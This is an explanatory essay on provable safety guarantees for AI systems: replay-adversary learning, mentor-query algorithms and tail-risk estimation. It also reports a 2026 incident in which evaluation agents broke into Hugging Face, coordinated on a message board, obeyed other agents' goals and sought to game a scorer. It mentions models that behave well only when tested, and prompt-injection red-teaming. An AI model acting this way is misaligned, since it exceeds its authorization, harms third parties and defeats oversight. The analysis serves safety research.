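Errors at the boundary are often small ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first bad plan exceeds the limit by at most 1/2, the next by at most 1/4, and so on. If the chance of a catastrophe is at most L times the excess, as under local generalization, the expected harm over all rounds is at most

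$$\frac{L}{8}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots\right)=\frac{L}{4},$$

and less than L/4,000 of it comes after the tenth round. If going over the limit by any amount is fatal, the chance of surviving the first ten rounds is one in 1,024. The worthless candidate with a score of 20 is a different kind of danger, because it can be arbitrarily far from anything acceptable. Caution near the boundary would not help against it.

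### Learning from one's own mistakes as if they were true

The auditor in the last example always tells the truth, but a system that trains on data its earlier versions produced has no guarantee that the data is correct. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) mentions content-moderation systems that treat an older model's decisions as correct answers, and analyses this kind of feedback with a "replay adversary".

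In each round t, the learner first commits to a complete rule $\hat h_t$, which covers every possible input. The adversary then presents an input $x_t$ with a label $y_t$ that is either true or a repeat of what one of the learner's earlier rules would have said:

$$y_t=f^*(x_t)\quad\text{or}\quad y_t=\hat h_i(x_t)\ \text{ for some } i<t.$$

Here $f^*$ is the target rule. The learner isn't told which kind of label it has received. A mistake counts only if the label was true and the learner's current rule disagreed with it.

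Suppose there are 1,000 levels of danger and the assistant's first rule refuses everything from level 500 up. It learns that it should have acted on a request at level 600, so its second rule refuses only from level 800 up. The two rules disagree about level 700, and the correct cut-off could still be on either side of it. Any later label for level 700 might be copied from one of the old rules, so the assistant can never find out the right answer there. The adversary can send level 700 in every round and label it the opposite of the assistant's current answer. At least half of those labels will match one of the two possible answers, and the adversary can make that the correct answer at the end. The assistant will then have been wrong in at least half of the rounds.

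The solution is to move the cut-off in only one direction. Dmitriev and colleagues' learner starts by acting on every request and lowers its cut-off only when a request it would have acted on is labelled "refuse". Its rules never refuse a request that should be acted on, so a repeated "refuse" label is always correct, and the learner ignores repeated "act" labels. With 1,000 levels, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes. The halving algorithm makes at most nine with truthful labels, but when labels may be repeats, no learner can improve on the bound of 1,000 by more than a constant factor.

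This learner acts until somebody tells it not to, so all its mistakes are dangerous. For a cut-off, the argument works equally well in reverse. An assistant can begin by refusing everything and raise its cut-off only when it receives a label of "act", so that all its mistakes are needless refusals.

For a general class, the optimal number of mistakes equals what Dmitriev and colleagues call the extended threshold dimension. The ordinary threshold dimension is, roughly, the length of the longest list of inputs on which the class contains every possible cut-off. The extended version adapts this to classes without the structure that the learner above depends on, which is that for any group of rules in the class, some single rule in the class refuses exactly the requests they all refuse. Some classes have a small, fixed Littlestone dimension but an arbitrarily large extended threshold dimension,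 so a class can be easy to learn from true labels and very hard to learn from a mixture.

The false labels from replay do most of their damage when an adversary also chooses the inputs. When the inputs are random, the number of mistakes for cut-offs is at most of order log T, however many levels there are. The model includes no source for adversarial inputs, because the learner's past outputs affect only the labels. The clearest evidence of outputs coming back as inputs is a case in which AI agents read and acted on each other's messages.

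### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a specified software vulnerability to obtain a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

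The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

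The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They could work out the flags by other means, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show them how to pass this check. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The AI systems found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in finding solutions in 89, though METR didn't have time to inspect these classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

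The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the agents were optimizing for a scorer that they had partly imagined. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

The real scoring may have encouraged them too. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so under that scoring, cheating was the better choice if it had any chance of passing.

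The incident is good evidence that dangerous inputs don't require a human attacker. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, and nobody had selected the unsolved tasks to make the agents misbehave.

The agents then became a source of inputs for each other. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active there during it. Over 90 per cent of them joined in. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer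 of private data.

It is weaker evidence about deployed systems. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Applied evenly, that reduction would leave seven of the 700 participants, but the true effect could be much larger or smaller because a single agent started the main message board and others recruited each other.

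OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, long persistence and other agents' messages. How unusual it was is disputed. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of an NBC News report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, says that California has sued OpenAI over the incident. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public. Even if accurate, these figures don't give a rate without the total number of tests. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

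### The worst case or only a bad region

None of these processes is certain to find the worst possible input. A random search of ten million candidates will usually find kinds of failure that make up at least one in a few million candidates, but it will almost certainly miss a single fatal prompt among $10^{5000}$. A search that learns from each result can find much rarer failures, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to locate one point among a million. Reinforcement training and repeated bargaining both learn from results, but this helps them find a failure only if nearby inputs give some hint of it.

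To tell whether a process has found an isolated point or part of a larger bad region, a developer can change the failing input slightly. If most rewordings also fail, the failure occupies a region, and the developer has a fair chance of finding others like it by sampling. If only the exact string fails, a little random noise would remove the danger, as in the smoothed models.

Another way is to try the same input on other systems. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes researchers doing this with the planted instructions from the second competition. Some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios, and attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. This suggests that the models share a weakness. But He and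 Zharmagambetov report 95 successful attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model, so some failures are less widely shared.

Developers can also learn from how hard it is to find new failures after they repair known ones. If each new failure takes more effort to find than the last, the developer may be exhausting a region of inputs that cause failures. If the effort stays the same, many failures probably remain. CAISI concluded from earlier experiments that tests of agents have to adapt, because red-teamers can discover new weaknesses after developers address the known ones.

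Needing more effort to find each worse input doesn't prove that a search is close to the worst case, because the search may be stuck. We can measure how far it still has to go only in problems small enough to calculate the true worst case, as Daga and Ramu did for an alarm with 4,095 possible readings, and nobody can do this for prompts.

The Hugging Face incident seems to have come from a wide region of bad inputs. A random sample of 20 ExploitGym tasks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the unsolved ones. The conditions around the tasks were more unusual. The agents had a very long time to work, training had rewarded some of them for probing their surroundings, and they had found a way to talk to each other. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, so a test with the same tasks but shorter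 runs could easily have missed the problem.

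## What a guarantee against catastrophe can promise

A test can miss the conditions under which a system fails, as shorter runs might have done before the Hugging Face incident. A proof can cover untested conditions, but only if they satisfy its assumptions. Besides their assumptions about inputs, the proofs rely on a mentor, a known class of policies or good advance estimates of danger, and any of these can fail even when the inputs meet the theorem's requirements.

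### Rehearsing in proportion to the danger

Ryan Carey and Jessica Taylor worked on an early model of this kind. In *Online Learning 2*, a learner chooses among several policies after a rehearsal phase, in which disasters do no harm because they happen in simulation or because a human overseer evaluates the proposed action without carrying it out. The inputs come from a known distribution. If a policy fails on one input in a billion, the learner needs about a billion samples from that distribution to see one failure. The model therefore gives the learner a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives dangerous inputs at least a known fraction of the weight they should have. If that fraction is a thousandth, about a thousand samples drawn from the guess will typically include a failure.

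A later version of the model allows adversarial inputs and mixes rehearsal with real action. In each round, the learner commits to a probability for each policy, and the adversary then sets every policy's reward and risk. The learner draws a policy and tosses a biased coin to decide whether the round is a rehearsal or real. A rehearsal reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing, while in a real round the learner earns the payoff without seeing it. At least one policy must be free of risk in every round.

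The payoff is the reward minus the risk divided by τ, a tolerance that might be as small as $10^{-20}$. Standard learners have regret proportional to the range of possible payoffs, so their bounds would contain a factor of $10^{20}$. The model avoids this by making rehearsal more likely when the danger is greater. If C is the risk of the chosen policy, the ideal probability of rehearsing is

$$\min\left(\frac{C}{z\tau},\,1\right),$$

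where z is a number the designer picks. The learner then always rehearses a choice whose risk exceeds zτ. Regret and the number of rehearsals both grow like $T^{5/6}$, whatever the value of τ. For a million rounds that is 100,000, before constants that depend on the number of policies and the quality of the estimates.

With $\tau=10^{-20}$ and a million rounds, the proof uses z = 10. No real action then carries a risk above $10^{-19}$, and the total risk is at most $10^{-13}$. This is very strong protection against an adversary, but it comes almost entirely from an assumption about estimates. The learner doesn't know C, so it needs estimates of the ideal rehearsal probability that are never too low, and these must sum to at most a constant multiple of the ideal total. Such estimates would be very hard to obtain, and one serious underestimate on a fatal action is enough to cause a disaster.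 There may also be no risk-free policy for a self-driving car, which can't simply stay still.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Plaut and colleagues don't need estimates of risk. Their main positive theorem relies on a mentor and on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. In each round it does the following:

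1. With a fixed probability, the assistant asks the mentor, whatever the input is. It then lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and checks what that policy would do.
3. It looks for an earlier input on which the mentor chose the same action. If it has one on record within a set distance, it goes ahead. If not, it asks the mentor.

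The theorem covers choices between two actions, with inputs that are points in n-dimensional space. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that meets one of two conditions. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, in which case an adversary may choose every input, or it has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth. In both cases,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right),$$

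$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}]=O\!\left(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+\operatorname{diam}(x)^n\right)\right).$$

L is the constant in local generalization, and diam(x) is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sequence. The factor 1/σ drops out under the Littlestone condition. If the inputs stay within a bounded region, the added risk and the share of requests that go to the mentor both tend to zero as T grows.

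The bound on risk is the number of departures from the mentor's policy multiplied by the most that each can cost. For a million requests and n = 1, the assistant asks at random in one round out of ten, and an input counts as familiar if it is within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. Leaving out d, L, σ and logarithms, this allows about 100 errors that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 0.01. The same calculation for more dimensions gives:

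| Input dimension n | Distance that counts as familiar | Factor in the added risk | Factor in the number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

In a space with many dimensions, most inputs are far from all earlier ones. To make fewer than T queries, the assistant has to treat quite different inputs as familiar, and each error can then do serious harm. More experience helps very slowly. Halving the factor in the risk takes a run eight times as long when n = 1, but about two million times as long when n = 10.

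The omitted terms also affect the size of the bound. With d = 1, L = 1 and random inputs (σ = 1), the formula for n = 1 gives 0.01 × 13.8, or about 14 per cent. With σ = 0.1 it gives 1.4, which is above 1 and so places no limit on a probability. The O notation also omits a constant, so these figures show how the bound behaves, not the true risk, which may be far lower.

The theorem nevertheless has two strengths that the earlier model lacks. The assistant never needs to know how dangerous anything is, so a single run satisfies the bound for every assignment of risks that obeys local generalization. Plaut and colleagues also prove the same bound for the sum of the per-round risks, so the theorem limits both the chance of a catastrophe and the expected number of catastrophes relative to the mentor's. However, the designer has to set the horizon T in advance, because the rate of random questions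 and the familiar distance depend on it. If an operator plans for a million requests and then handles ten million, the settings will be too lax.

### When actions change what comes next

In this theorem, the assistant and the mentor are compared on the same inputs. In many real tasks, a bad action leads to situations the mentor would never have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which the next situation depends on the current one and the action taken. Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent from the same place, run them separately, and compare their total rewards. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that picks the wrong door at the start loses almost all of the run's reward.

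The proof builds the agent in stages. It starts with a learner that would do well if it saw the right answer in every round, but gives it answers only in randomly chosen rounds. It then adds the rule about asking when an input is unfamiliar, which makes the total added risk shrink as the horizon grows. In the last stage, Plaut and colleagues leave the algorithm unchanged and show that any agent whose total added risk is small against every permitted adversary loses reward of at most T + 1 times that risk, because its history can rarely diverge from the mentor's.

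In the revised version of the paper, the bound on added risk is

$$O\!\left(L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\left(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\right)\right),$$

and the bound on lost reward is this multiplied by T. The power of T is slightly worse than before, but 1/σ is now added instead of multiplied. For the case above with n = 1, d = 1, L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula falls from 1.4 to 0.75. The factor in the number of queries falls from 100,000 to about 31,600.

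A guarantee that the agent loses little reward would be weak by itself, because an agent that ruins everything in the last 1 per cent of the run still collects almost all the reward. The bound on added risk rules this out, as long as the chance of ruin satisfies local generalization.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm "is not ready for practical usage". The bounds on reward and queries are barely sublinear when n is large. The agent must observe its situation fully, know the class of policies and measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples could spare the mentor much of the work, since the current agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

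### Attacking the mentor

Under the Littlestone condition, even a fully adaptive adversary cannot raise the added risk above the bound. An attacker would do better to target the mentor or the distance measure.

The bound on queries contains $\operatorname{diam}(x)^n$, and whoever sends the inputs can influence that term. For ten dimensions and a million requests, the familiar distance is 0.27. A ball of that radius fills about five millionths of a ten-dimensional unit cube, so covering the cube takes at least 200,000 balls. An attacker who always sends a request outside the existing balls can make the assistant ask the mentor at least 200,000 times. At a minute per answer, that takes about 3,400 hours. If inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, the attacker can force a question in every round.

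The bound on risk doesn't contain the diameter, so in the model a flood of questions makes more work for the mentor but does no harm. This holds because the mentor answers every question by the same fixed policy. A real supervisor with a long queue will answer some requests late and approve others out of habit. The company can limit how many questions each account can trigger, but then the assistant needs a safe default for questions that go unanswered, and refusal is not always safe.

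The guarantee only compares the assistant with the mentor, so it is weaker when the mentor answers hastily. Suppose a careful mentor has a 1 in 10 million chance of making a fatal decision on each request. Over a million requests, the mentor would have a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If haste raises the chance per request to 1 in a million, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 63 per cent. A tired mentor may also give different answers to the same request, in which case no policy in the class fits the answers and the theorem doesn't apply.

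The attacker can also look for a request that seems familiar but isn't. In the one-dimensional example, about 100 errors were tolerable because the loss from each was at most 0.0001. If the system underestimates a distance, it may treat a fatal request as a copy of a harmless one, and a single error can then cause the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues compare their need for exact distances to the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. Such an error could also happen by accident.

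### A dimension that is hard to compute

Relying on the Littlestone condition requires some idea of the dimension d. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate d to within a constant factor, even given a complete table of each rule's output on each input. The result assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve.

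Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this result to language models. They treat writing a response as online learning, in which the model predicts at each step whether a candidate token belongs to the safe response. The best possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Since nobody can approximate this number efficiently, they conclude that users can't predict how many mistakes a model will make before it responds. They also argue that attackers face the same difficulty and so can't predictably break the model's safeguards, a situation they call "safety symmetry".

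A bound can be useful without being exact. A company with 1,000 candidate policies knows from the halving algorithm's bound that the dimension is at most 9. The true dimension may be as low as 1, and the hardness result means that no fast general method can determine how loose the estimate is, but the mistake bound of 9 still holds. The hardness result also concerns the hardest classes, and a designer can choose a class whose dimension is easy to work out, such as the four rules in the backup example.

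Spelda and Stritecky mention learners whose mistake bounds don't require computing or approximating the dimension. These learners need an oracle that always supplies a rule consistent with everything seen so far, which Spelda and Stritecky consider impractical for complicated sequences.

The claim about attackers is weaker. Someone who wants a recipe for anthrax needs only one prompt that works, not the length of the worst possible sequence of mistakes. AISI's testers found such prompts for every system they tested without calculating any dimension. Spelda and Stritecky show that a prompt with a misleading hint made a model give the wrong answer to a question about their own topic. Their evidence that knowledge of the safe answer makes a model predictable also comes from only a handful of prompts.

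The more serious gap for language models is that a model with frozen parameters doesn't learn from its mistakes, so knowing d exactly would not limit how often it fails.

### Estimating the risk without finding a failure

A developer of a frozen model can ask a different question, namely how likely the model is to fail on a given distribution of inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains how one might answer it for failures too rare for anyone to find. Let M be the model, D the distribution and C a detector that outputs 1 for catastrophic actions. The goal is to estimate

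$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Sampling is hopeless for estimating a probability of catastrophe far below one in a billion, but the structure of the network might still reveal it. Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$.

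One way to do this for a whole network is to describe the inputs by an approximate distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculate how each layer changes it until the last layer's distribution gives the estimate. D can be ordinary traffic or the inputs a red team produces, and the method could estimate the red team's chance of success even if it has never succeeded. The Alignment Research Center particularly hopes to detect a system that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such a system would sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, so its estimated risk should be higher than a harmless system's, even if nobody ever saw it make that mistake.

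Assuming independence can make the estimate far too low. If one unusual circumstance activates all 20 features, the probability is 1 per cent instead of $10^{-40}$. The Alignment Research Center describes a simple network in which this kind of error is certain. The network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks that the two results match, which they always do. A method that handles one layer at a time treats the results as two unrelated coin tosses and estimates the chance of a match at 50 per cent.

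Exact estimates are out of reach in general, because the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center uses logical formulas to illustrate what may still be possible. Each formula combines many conditions, and a random assignment of true and false has a 7/8 chance of satisfying any one of them. If 100 such conditions are chosen at random, a sensible estimate of the chance of satisfying them all is $(7/8)^{100}$, or 1.6 in a million. That estimate can be far too low if somebody picked the formula because it is easy to satisfy. The distinction between chosen and random cases applies here to the system instead of its inputs. Training also picks a network instead of drawing it at random, so a good estimate has to account for how training chose it.

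Even an accurate estimate depends on the input distribution D and the catastrophe detector C. If a system would misbehave on one particular occasion, and the testers can't produce an input resembling that occasion, the estimate will miss the danger. The detector would probably be a weaker AI system that the developer trusts, and a stronger system might find harmful actions that the detector can't recognize.

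So far, methods that look for failures have usually done better in experiments. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small language models. Extrapolating from the model's internal values worked better than plain sampling, and importance sampling worked better than both. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the difference. But according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and the estimate falls to zero. Underestimating risk in this way is the most dangerous error for a developer who wants reassurance.

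*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to responses. Its method draws them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the real one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful response one time in ten, and each such response is a thousand times less likely from the real model, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk that small, whereas 500 samples from the real model would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful response. But this measures the risk of one known prompt, and estimating the risk of a deployment also requires knowing which prompts will arrive.

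*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that uses no samples and beats sampling, in theory and in experiments, for simple networks with random parameters. Those networks are untrained, so the method doesn't yet have to account for what training selected.

### Three guarantees for one deployment

The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical company. Its assistant handles a million requests a year to delete backups, and any wrong decision, including a wrong refusal, is fatal to the business. An engineer acts as mentor and can answer 10,000 questions a year.

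Suppose first that the company can write down 1,000 policies and is sure that the engineer follows one of them. The assistant asks whenever the policies not yet ruled out disagree about a request. Each answer rules out at least one policy, so for any sequence of requests, the assistant asks at most 999 times and never departs from the engineer's policy. A learner that guessed instead would make at most 9 mistakes, but that is too many when each mistake is fatal.

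Now suppose the engineer applies a cut-off that could lie anywhere on a danger scale from 0 to 1. The company can't list the policies, but it believes that requests are smooth with σ = 0.1 relative to a uniform distribution of scores. The assistant again asks whenever past answers leave doubt, so it makes no errors while the engineer has time to reply. The smoothness assumption limits the number of questions. For any δ, at most 1/δ answers can shorten the range in doubt by δ or more. An answer that shortens it by less requires a request within δ of one end of the range, which has a chance of at most 2δ/σ per round. The expected number of questions is therefore at most

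$$\frac1\delta+\frac{2\delta T}{\sigma},$$

and the best choice of δ makes this $2\sqrt{2T/\sigma}$, or about 8,900. The chance of needing more than 10,000 is negligible.

Finally, suppose the company uses a frozen model without a mentor. An estimator puts the chance of a fatal decision on an ordinary request at 5 in a billion, which comes to 0.5 per cent over the year.

| | Any sequence | Smooth inputs | Probability estimate |
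|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about requests | None | No kind of request is more than 10 times its base rate | Same distribution as in the estimate |
| Other main assumption | Engineer's policy is on the list | Engineer uses a cut-off | Estimator and detector are accurate |
| Promise for the year | No added risk, at most 999 questions | Practically no added risk, about 8,900 questions on average at most | About 0.5% risk |
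| What breaks it | A policy missing from the list | Requests with exactly chosen scores | New traffic, or a shared failing request |

An attacker who can set scores exactly affects these arrangements very differently. With the list of policies, the attacker can at most use up 999 questions. With the cut-off, the attacker can send scores that move inward from one end of the range in doubt, in steps so small that each answer reveals almost nothing. An attacker with slightly more than 1 per cent of the traffic can use up the engineer's 10,000 answers this way. The attacker then sends midpoints, and if the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere in the remaining range, the company has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten of them. The estimate gives no protection against an attacker who finds one failing request and sends it.

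The list of policies can fail even without an attacker. If the engineer would make an exception that nobody wrote down, the remaining policies may all agree on the wrong answer, and the assistant will act without asking. A longer list makes this less likely but can require the assistant to ask more questions. With a million policies that each single out a different request, it might have to ask about almost everything.

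The estimate is more useful if there is a limit on how far the traffic can change. If it is correct for ordinary traffic and the requests are smooth relative to that traffic with σ = 0.1, the chance of a fatal decision rises at most tenfold in each round, so the risk for the year is at most 5 per cent. The bound is also 5 per cent if the traffic stays the same but the estimator understates the risk by a factor of ten. With both the change in traffic and the estimator's error, the bound is 50 per cent.
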